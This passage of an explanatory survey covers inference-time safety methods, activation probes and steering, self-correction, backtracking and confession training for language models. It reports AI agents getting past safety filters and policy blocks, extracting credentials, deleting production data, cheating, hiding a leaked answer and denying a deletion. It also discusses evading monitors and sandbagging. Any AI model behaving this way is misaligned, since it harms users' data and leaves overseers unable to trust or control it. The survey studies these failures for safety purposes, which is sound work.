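Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates. The filter's answers were more often harmless than those of controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the filter is more robust to noise, because it was already ahead on all three datasets without noise. They had set λ for controlled decoding to 0.2, so the harm estimates could change the odds between two tokens by at most 22 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, moderately strong noise lowered the filter's share of harmless answers from 93.5 to 85.0 per cent, while controlled decoding's share rose from 79.5 to 82.5 per cent.

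### When the harm estimate is wrong

Choosing from more plans can make a flawed value function more dangerous. Suppose 1 per cent of the plans an agent writes are harmful, but the value function rates them as safer than all the others. An agent that writes ten plans and chooses the highest-rated one will choose a harmful plan 9.6 per cent of the time. With a hundred plans, it will do so 63 per cent of the time.

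Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They show that as best-of-n uses more candidates, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. When quality suffers, it usually rises and then falls while the score keeps improving. Their remedy is to stop adding candidates when quality is near its peak, or to choose among the candidates with some randomness, but finding the peak requires true quality scores for a sample of answers.

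A developer who measures success with the same score that guides the model may not notice the fall. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), which guides a model with a separate value module, measures safety partly with the discriminator that helps guide it. It also reports how often attacks succeed on HarmBench, a separate benchmark, which is the more convincing test.

Guidance can also lead a model to write texts unlike those the value function was trained on, which came from the original model. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating new texts with guidance, labelling them and retraining the value function on them. On multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 77.5 per cent of the time. *Saffron-1* (2025) instead restricts the search to avoid unfamiliar texts. Neither method covers unusual user requests,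 such as a new kind of jailbreak. Einbinder and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover them either, because they don't come from the calibration mix.

Harm that becomes visible late is harder to prevent. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the value function could usually separate safe from unsafe answers within their first quarter, probably because many of the requests were openly harmful. But at an even-odds cut-off, it flagged only 53 per cent of unsafe BeaverTails answers in the first quarter and 71 per cent in the second. For an agent, the harm may depend on something that isn't in the text, such as whether a folder has a backup.

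For agents, a whole action is often a better unit to check than a token. The first few tokens of a delete command may not reveal which folder it will remove, but the complete command does, and the software can still stop it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each action before it runs, using examples that share a context but differ in whether the next action is safe. On two benchmarks, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3 per cent, while the agents' usefulness fell by only 2.8 points.

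Even an exact value function can underrate rare disasters. An action with a 1 per cent chance of the worst possible harm has an expected harm of 0.01, so reweighting with λ = 3 lowers its relative odds by only 3 per cent. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points to this weakness in methods that control only average harm. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safety with probability one instead of on average, but if the estimate of harm is learned, the guarantee still depends on it. A developer could also score severe harms on a steeper scale, similar to how the function in the regret example weighted large losses more than proportionally.

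### Computation and access

A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so estimating the harm of every possible next token would be very slow. Han and colleagues score only the k most likely tokens and give the rest the average value. If the language model uses m units of computation per token and the value function uses n, guided decoding takes about m + kn units per token. With k at 20 and a value function as large as the model, that is 21 times the computation of ordinary decoding. With a value function one-seventh the size, it is about four times. Han and colleagues found that smaller value functions worked less well, but one with 1 billion parameters still improved a model with 7 billion.

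Einbinder and colleagues avoid running a second large model. Their filter adds little work when the first candidate passes, but rejections slow it down. At the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF, all 40 candidates often failed, and the software used the least risky one. *Saffron-1* uses a special scoring model to reduce the number of calls, but each tokenizer needs its own version of that model.

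Someone who uses a model through a company's interface may not be able to guide it, because reweighting needs token probabilities and Einbinder and colleagues' filter needs internal activations. Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 using only the five most likely tokens, which OpenAI's interface provided. When the prompt included an example, this guidance raised the model's success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8 to 84.5 per cent. If an interface returns only finished text, the user can still choose among whole answers.

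People who have the weights don't face these limits, but they can also run the model without the decoder. *Saffron-1* therefore says its approach can protect only closed models. To keep the improvement in an open model, a developer would have to train the guided behaviour into the weights.

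## Signals of wrongdoing inside the model

An agent that is about to delete unsaved files may represent the danger internally without writing about it. Researchers look for such signals in the model's activations. These are the numbers it computes as it processes each token, and unlike the weights, they change with the text.

Claude models have repeatedly taken actions while their activations marked those actions as unsafe or against the rules. This signal seems to prevent harm mainly when it leads the model to deliberate, or when researchers amplify it until the model refuses. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models.

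### Reading and steering activations

The activations at one token form a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a formula that estimates from h whether a concept is present. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed amount and adds up the results:

score = w · h

Researchers choose w by comparing activations on texts that involve the concept with activations on similar texts that don't.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild h from a few directions, called features, out of a large collection:

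h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is its strength. At any one token, most strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, so a name such as "unsafe and risky code" is an interpretation. A feature can be active just because the model is reading about the concept.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derived an emotion vector for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each emotion. An emotion's vector is the average activation across its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral texts, since these probably reflected something other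 than emotion.

A probe can show that a signal is present, but not that it affects behaviour. Steering tests for an effect by adding a direction v to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. As with value-guided decoding, new conversations are unaffected once the steering stops.

### Acts that went ahead despite a signal

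Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines destructive and overeager acts by earlier versions of the model, drawn from training and from the company's own coding sessions. While the model carried out these acts, features that indicated an unsafe action or a broken rule were often active. Anthropic believes that such acts are much rarer and less severe in the final version.

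In one session, an agent lacked the credentials for a task. When the user insisted that the agent had done the task before, it searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, but so were features for persisting after failure and trying another method. Anthropic speculates that the push to finish the task outweighed the signal of risk. Similarly, the men with high psychopathy scores in Baskin-Sommers and colleagues' study felt regret but made little use of it.

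A model can represent that an act breaks a rule without treating that as a reason against it. In another session, a safety filter blocked something the agent was writing. The agent agreed that the block was right and then planned a way around it. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the output of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in plain language, suggested that the agent treated its workaround as legitimate. Activation verbalizers can invent details.

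In a few rare cases, the agent also hid what it had done. One agent had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, so the leak was probably accidental. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The agent then submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened its stated margin of uncertainty to avoid suspicion. The harm signal here came after the act and led to neither repair nor confession. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

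### Deliberation and destructive acts

Anthropic studied what makes a destructive act more or less likely by collecting real sessions in which the agent had done something hard to undo without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the act and had the model write new continuations. Because these continuations started from the same history, the researchers could change the model's activations and see whether the destructive act became more common.

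Deliberating first in its written reasoning made the model less likely to act destructively. The researchers then steered the model with many emotion vectors, features and persona vectors (directions for personality traits), and three groups of these had reliable effects.

| Direction added | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
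| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Surprisingly, steering a model towards peacefulness makes it more destructive. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once and negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act. The pattern also appeared without steering: positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative and careful ones less active, in the steps before a destructive act than in the steps before harmless deliberation in similar transcripts.

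The two tests agree, which is good evidence that these directions matter. It is weaker evidence that they work through deliberation, because the steering could have changed deliberation and destructiveness separately. Steering the model while preventing it from deliberating would help settle this. The negative emotions that Anthropic names are frustration and paranoia, so the result doesn't show that guilt has a special role. Because every transcript had originally ended badly, the steering test can't show how often a more paranoid agent would delay sensible work.

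The finding gives developers a reason to prompt an agent to reflect before a risky command, because reflection seems to make the risks more prominent. It may also be a reason to be wary of instructions that only put an agent at ease, though none of these tests used a prompt to do that.

### Why a weak signal can make harm more likely

Anthropic's researchers steered the agent that had searched for credentials, using the feature for unsafe and risky code. When they suppressed the feature, the agent didn't consider searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it strongly, the agent also stopped searching, but often by calling the task unsafe and refusing to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad act more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

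Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the act and a negative connotation. A little amplification brings the idea to the fore, while a lot of it triggers a refusal. Let i be the probability that the model considers the act and f the probability that it refuses after considering it. Then

P(act) = i(1 − f)

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the rate can rise and then fall.

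| Feature | Considers the act (i) | Then refuses (f) | Commits the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Moderately amplified | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Strongly amplified | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows are equally safe, but the user gets the task done in the first and usually gets a refusal in the last. Suppression has its own risk, because a model that doesn't detect unsafe code might write it whenever someone asks.

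The researchers also compared the feature's direction with the emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This fits the idea of a negative connotation, but the similarity was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Most of what the feature represents therefore lies outside these emotions.

These results suggest that representing harm and refusing are partly separate steps in a model. The feature was active at its normal strength while the agent carried on, and refusals appeared only when researchers made the feature much stronger. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature that leads to refusal in one version of a model may therefore do something else in the next, even if it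 is just as active.

### Awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic found this gap between awareness and action again in Claude Mythos 5. In its *System Card* for the model (June 2026), the company concludes that the model is aware that some reckless acts are transgressive while it engages in them. In one test that forbade internet access, the model's written reasoning described its next step as a simple connection check, but its command disguised a web address to get past a filter. The researchers read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, another tool that translates activations into words, and the readout described the disguise as a deliberate trick.

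Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it lists awareness of destructive or out-of-scope acts among the most common patterns in the readouts. Another pattern was an internal representation of consent the user had never given. For example, after a policy block stopped an agent from deleting rows in a live database, the agent used a workaround, and readouts from just before it acted suggested that it represented the user as having approved. Such false consent could weaken a harm signal. Erlandsson and colleagues found something comparable in people, who expected less guilt when they had less responsibility.

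By September, Anthropic had also found cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 did something it internally represented as wrong and described it as routine. In other cases, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), it reasoned at length about a harmful act after the readouts suggested it had already decided to do it. This seems to conflict with *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which found that the decision to refuse was not complete before the reasoning began. Both findings could be right, though, because that study covered refusals in general, while Anthropic's researchers were looking for troubling exceptions.

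In all three cases, the researchers mainly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. If awareness had stopped the model from acting, there would usually have been nothing to flag. The readouts therefore show that awareness can fail to prevent an act, but not how often it prevents one. Anthropic also warns that these tools can hallucinate, and that a readout shows the model associating its situation with a concept, not necessarily reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

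The Opus 5 tests provide some evidence of success, though it comes from what the model wrote rather than from its activations. Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and a grader flagged 18 as unusual. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score more points but decided against using it, for example because it would be a "hack".

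Anthropic has since tried to measure whether an internal state shapes what a model does. In its November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that such a score does not show the direction or size of the effect. The objection would be just as serious for awareness of wrongdoing, where a high score could mean that the model stopped or that it hid what it had done.

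### Predicting a harmful act before it happens

Some internal signals appear before the model writes anything. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors at the last token before Claude's reply and found that their activity there predicted their activity in the reply. Einbinder and colleagues' value function makes a more direct prediction from activations, though on one dataset it missed many unsafe answers early on.

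Harmful acts by agents are rare, so even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose one step in 1,000 is destructive, and a probe catches 90 per cent of those steps but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 steps, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Blocking every flagged step would make the agent tiresome to use. It would be better to make the agent deliberate before it continues, which does little harm when the alarm is false and seems to reduce destructive acts when it is correct.

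A probe for wrongdoing also can't warn of a harm that the model doesn't represent. The agent that found the leaked answer by accident had no worrying feature active when it wrote its search. In the disk-space example, an agent that mistakes a folder of unsaved work for old backups would probably delete it without activating any such feature.

### Emotions or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues call the effects of emotion vectors "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. In one experiment, they asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points,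 and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that Claude had preferred half the time would win about 77 per cent of its comparisons with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

The vectors also affected misconduct, including blackmail and reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased reward hacking, whereas negative emotions made destructive acts rarer in Mythos Preview. The results may differ because the acts do. Negative emotions may give an agent a reason to pause before it rushes into deleting files, but an agent that has run out of honest options may already have thought about the problem for a long time.

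*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that these vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People use the language of desperation to describe having few options left, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would respond to that situation too. The situation could then drive the cheating, and the emotion vector would be a rough proxy for the situation.

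The best evidence for this view is that paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive acts, although one is an emotional state and the other a personality trait. Both could put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris also points out that steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat without visible desperation, whereas steering it away from calm made it both cheat and write agitated text. This is less convincing, because a desperate person can also write calmly.

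Peiris's third example is a proof that Mythos Preview could not complete. The desperation vector rose while the model struggled and fell when it chose a trivial shortcut. The hope and satisfaction vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion, but people are often pleased with wrong answers they believe are right.

Peiris considers the situational account simpler, because it explains destructive acts, cheating and concealment with a single mechanism. It is also very flexible, since one can describe almost any act as what an agent in that situation would do. Peiris suggests tests that could separate the two accounts. Researchers could measure emotion vectors during the cover-ups, which Anthropic analysed with features and verbal readouts but without reporting emotion vectors. If those vectors showed little activity while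 the features for concealment were strongly active, a monitor based only on emotion vectors would miss some of the most serious misconduct. Researchers could also check whether features for cheating become active before the desperation vector rises, which would suggest that desperation is not the cause.

Steering can change behaviour under either account, so the disagreement matters most for monitoring. Until somebody runs these tests, developers would be wise to monitor directly for concealment and rule-breaking, as well as for emotions.

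### Rewarding an act that the model marks as wrong

During its training, Claude Mythos Preview had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, it had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this plan, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The model went ahead anyway and produced a valid solution.

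Emptying files that somebody wanted deleted is hardly a moral failing, and Peiris's objection applies here too, since the feature might track getting round a restriction rather than anything like guilt. Anthropic worries that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as wrong. That lesson might spread to other kinds of misconduct through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault changes behaviour much more widely.

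Nobody has shown that this episode had such an effect, but training did make some misconduct more common. Anthropic took transcripts that led up to bad acts and compared how the model continued them before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and overeager acts increased most, while deception and destructive acts became somewhat less common. The researchers traced some of the changes to training examples that rewarded closely related behaviour.

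Anthropic found the guilt feature by monitoring activations during training. Software flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set, a Claude model grouped the results, and staff reviewed the most concerning ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. The company sometimes fixed problems it found through monitoring, but it never trained either model directly on the readings. This seems wise, because a model rewarded for low readings on a guilt probe might learn to do the same things without activating the probe.

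A guilt signal probably doesn't last long by itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current token rather than maintaining a lasting state, although the model can look back at earlier tokens in the same context. When the next task starts with an empty context, only the changes that the reward made to the weights remain. In the case of the missing deletion tool, the developer's best options are therefore to repair the training task or to reward the model for reporting the problem.

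## Correction and confession after the answer

A model can respond in several ways after writing something harmful. In a confession, it leaves its answer unchanged and writes a separate report on how far the answer followed its instructions. In review and rewrite, it criticises the answer and writes a new one. In backtracking, it stops partway through the answer, discards the harmful passage and continues from an earlier point. Developers often train a model beforehand to confess or backtrack, but its weights don't change while it does so.

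Correction and confession after an answer can repair the output or reveal a fault, but there is little evidence that they make a model less likely to commit the same fault in a new conversation. Models that have learned to confess still misbehave in their main answers.

### Review and rewrite

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. Without outside feedback, accuracy usually fell. The last column of the table gives the results when software used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

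| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that several of those gains came from using an answer key. A key can raise a model's score even if the model learns nothing from reviewing its answers. The common-sense questions have five options each, so if GPT-3.5 had made up to two random guesses among the remaining options on each question it got wrong, its score would have risen to 87.9 per cent.

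A review can also spoil answers that were right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

which is an improvement only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on school maths, the review would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The better a model's first answers are, the more accurate its review has to be. The same is true of harm, where a spoiled answer will often be a needless refusal.

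Huang and colleagues also found that the same information worked better before the answer than after it in one task, writing a text that contains a given list of concepts. In an earlier study, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first answer, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

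Newer models do better, at least when they can easily check their answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Self-correction removed about 66 per cent of errors on average on SAT problems, which are logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5's results as percentages of all questions.

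| Test | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT logic puzzles | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

The model abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers on the expert questions, so it was probably close to guessing both when it first answered and when it revised. It abandoned none of its right answers on the logic puzzles. Some harms resemble the logic puzzles because a model can check for them fairly easily, such as whether a reply contains a slur or whether a command would delete a particular folder. It is much harder to check whether medical advice will hurt the person who asked for it.

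### When an outside check helps

An outside check helps when it supplies something the model doesn't know, such as the result of running a program. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its earlier answer and tries again. On questions that require combining several facts, average accuracy fell from 80.8 to 69.5 per cent with Reflexion alone, but rose to 88.0 per cent when the models could also use outside tools.

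Models can sometimes correct their answers without outside tools, and using tools does not guarantee improvement. Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own feedback, raised the score on the same questions to 85.5 per cent, while CRITIC, which uses tools, lowered school maths scores by 9 points. Models with built-in reasoning gained little from any of the methods, perhaps because they already correct themselves as they reason.

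The check can be simple. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that models could correct their mistakes if someone told them where the mistakes were. For the disk-space agent, a list of the unsaved files in a folder might be enough. But the model also has to use what it is told. In tests of moral self-correction, *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models tended to follow their own reasoning even when outside feedback was more helpful.

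A user's doubt is a poor substitute for such a check. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that merely challenging a model's answers lowered its accuracy, so a retraction is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Settling on one answer after several rounds doesn't prove much either. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance levels off as the model becomes less uncertain, but a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

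### Backtracking

An ordinary model can't delete a token it has written, and a harmful beginning makes a harmful continuation more likely. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe and then start again. The software shows the user only the text after the reset, but the harmful beginning stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer answer.

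The first of two training stages showed the model unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe answer, without training it to write the unsafe part. The second used pairs of answers to teach it when to reset and when not to. After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2 per cent of safety tests, compared with 49.9 per cent after both.

Backtracking cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2 to 1.5 per cent, and that of the smaller Gemma-2-2B from 10.8 to 6.1 per cent. It helped most against attackers who wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. This attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time against the ordinary Llama model, but only 2.6 per cent against the backtracking one. The model also discarded some safe beginnings, though it almost never backtracked on ordinary requests. Users waited about a second longer for answers to safety-test prompts.

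Starting again is wasteful if one sentence in a long answer is bad. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to state how many tokens to delete and then continue from there. During training, another model judged the results and gave these rewards:

| What the model wrote | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe text throughout | +1 |
| A violation, deleted and replaced with safe, useful text | +1 |
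| A failed correction | −0.2 |
| A needless deletion | −0.5 |
| A violation left in place | −1 |

A model receives the same reward for making a mistake and fixing it as for never making it. Its only incentive to avoid the mistake is the risk that the correction will fail.

On a set of harmful requests, Sel and colleagues found that the ordinary model gave harmful output 24 per cent of the time and the trained model 1 per cent. When they blocked the backtracking tokens, the trained model's rate rose to 18 per cent. So about three-quarters of the improvement depended on being able to backtrack during use, and the rest came from a change in how the model wrote before any backtracking. That second part is small, since reinforcement learning without backtracking had already lowered the rate to 22 per cent.

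A model may not need a special token to recover from flawed reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, which starts a model with flawed reasoning during training and rewards it for recovering. In the paper's comparison, RECAP gave safer answers and fewer needless refusals than reset-token backtracking.

### What can still be taken back

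Backtracking protects the user only if the software removes harmful text before the user reads it. Sel and colleagues' method therefore holds back a small buffer of recent tokens, so that the signal can come after the model has written the harmful words but before the user sees them.

An agent's actions are harder to undo than text. If the software runs each command as soon as the model has written it, a reset one token later won't restore a deleted folder. A developer can avoid this by holding the command until the model has reviewed it, so that a retrospective signal about the draft becomes an anticipatory signal about the action. YoloFS, the file system that stages an agent's changes, goes further and lets the agent see the effects before they become permanent.

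Undoing the harm after a model has acted can depend on things outside the model, such as backups. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files survived only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

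InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts a developer's post about an incident in September. He had told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone, but the test folder contained 614 links to the originals. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files. Without being asked, it then told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The warning was honest and prompt, but the agent had also destroyed the saved history he needed to restore the files.

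### Confessions with their own reward

A model that has cheated on a task may hide it, because a truthful answer would earn less reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate judge rewards the report only for honesty. This doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

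OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the confession training took place 25 per cent of the time, on different examples from the answer training.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why we shouldn't expect the model to learn to deceive the second judge too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance. The trick earns more on average. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but the truth is easy to tell and verify, because the model can point to the trick. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more than lying.

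OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the answers became more deceptive and the judge caught fewer of these failures in them, but the model came to confess to nearly all of them.

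### What the model confessed and what it missed

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes 12 tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, including invented facts, broken instructions and cheating on impossible tasks. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of all runs, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of the runs, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked almost 9 per cent of its violations.

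The results for invented facts, or hallucinations, allow a more direct estimate. Across five tests, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2 per cent of runs, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9 per cent, so it confessed to about 93 per cent of its hallucinations. In another 11 per cent of runs it confessed when it had not hallucinated, which means more than one confession in five was false. Software that rejected every answer with a confession would therefore discard many good ones.

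OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deception but less so about harm, since an agent that mistakes unsaved work for old backups won't know it has anything to confess. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might answer everything on the form honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's confession detected less than one that read its chain of thought, although in some cases the confession improved detection.

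The confessions did not make the answers better, because the reward for honesty gives the model no reason to change its answers. OpenAI writes of the confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." A developer could still use a confession to prevent harm by holding back the answer until software has read the confession, then asking the model to rewrite the answer.

### Admitting hidden goals

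In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) measured whether a model that had learned to admit its faults also behaved better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In half, the model gave a false answer to a factual question and then admitted this when asked. In the other half, it gave a true answer and confirmed it.

They then gave the model tasks with a secret goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task, it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to having one when it did, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

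The training had no significant effect on how often the model achieved its secret goals or went undetected by a monitor. The model learned to tell the truth about sharing the user's location, but it still shared the location.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The trained model also became worse at following system instructions that conflicted with a user's request, obeying them 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Some of its candour may therefore have been disobedience, since the system instructions told it to keep the secret. The goals were also written in the prompt, and a goal learned in training might be harder for a model to describe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) has some encouraging evidence on this point. As a model was trained to switch to French in response to a trigger, its reports of the behaviour stayed close to zero until it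 had acquired the behaviour, and then rose sharply.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model only on the honest admissions and not on the false answers before them. This is probably because GPT-4.1 was already honest about simple factual mistakes, so training on the admissions alone had nothing to correct. Learning to give false answers made the model less honest, and the admissions could then correct that.

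This makes OpenAI's results harder to interpret, because its tests tempted the model to misbehave, not to lie about it afterwards. Barak and colleagues report that the model was more often unsure whether it had misbehaved before training, and more often said plainly that it had after training. The change could just as well come from greater thoroughness as from greater honesty. Thorough confessions are useful too, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work on a model with a reason to lie. A better test would start with a model that conceals its misconduct when asked to confess.

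It is also unclear whether confessions need a separate channel. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat also improved its self-reports. The paper's own method keeps an honest reporter in an add-on to the weights, which the software switches off while the main model works, so training the reporter can neither harm nor improve the main model.

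### What an apology shows

Repairing a harm is different from reforming, and a person can promise both in an apology and then do neither. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) divides an apology into twelve components, including accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, expressing regret, offering repair and promising reform. Following through on those promises is a separate component, and the only one of these that a language model can't supply just by writing text.

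On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from the agent's written confession. The agent also admitted that it had guessed instead of checking, as Ground News' *'I Violated Every Principle I Was Given'* reports. The confession didn't restore the data, and the company had a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

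Such a confession shows that the model can recognise the fault once the evidence is in its context. It isn't good evidence of why the model acted, because the model writes its explanation afterwards, often in reply to an angry user, and models tend to give way when challenged. Models also sometimes deny a fault. Li and colleagues mention a Replit agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and then denied it.

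An apology can increase the risk if it restores trust that the system hasn't earned. Harland and colleagues describe apology as a way to repair trust, and note that too much trust leads people to rely on a system when they shouldn't. An agent's promise to check first next time doesn't change its policy, so it may have no effect in the next session. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups would protect the company better than an apology.

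## Agents given a simulated sense of guilt

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, gave a simulated military robot a variable called guilt and used it to alter the robot's behaviour during a mission. The variable is a number that the software raises after the robot does unexpected damage. Researchers have since tried something similar with language model agents, adding a sentence about guilt to the context after the agent does something forbidden.

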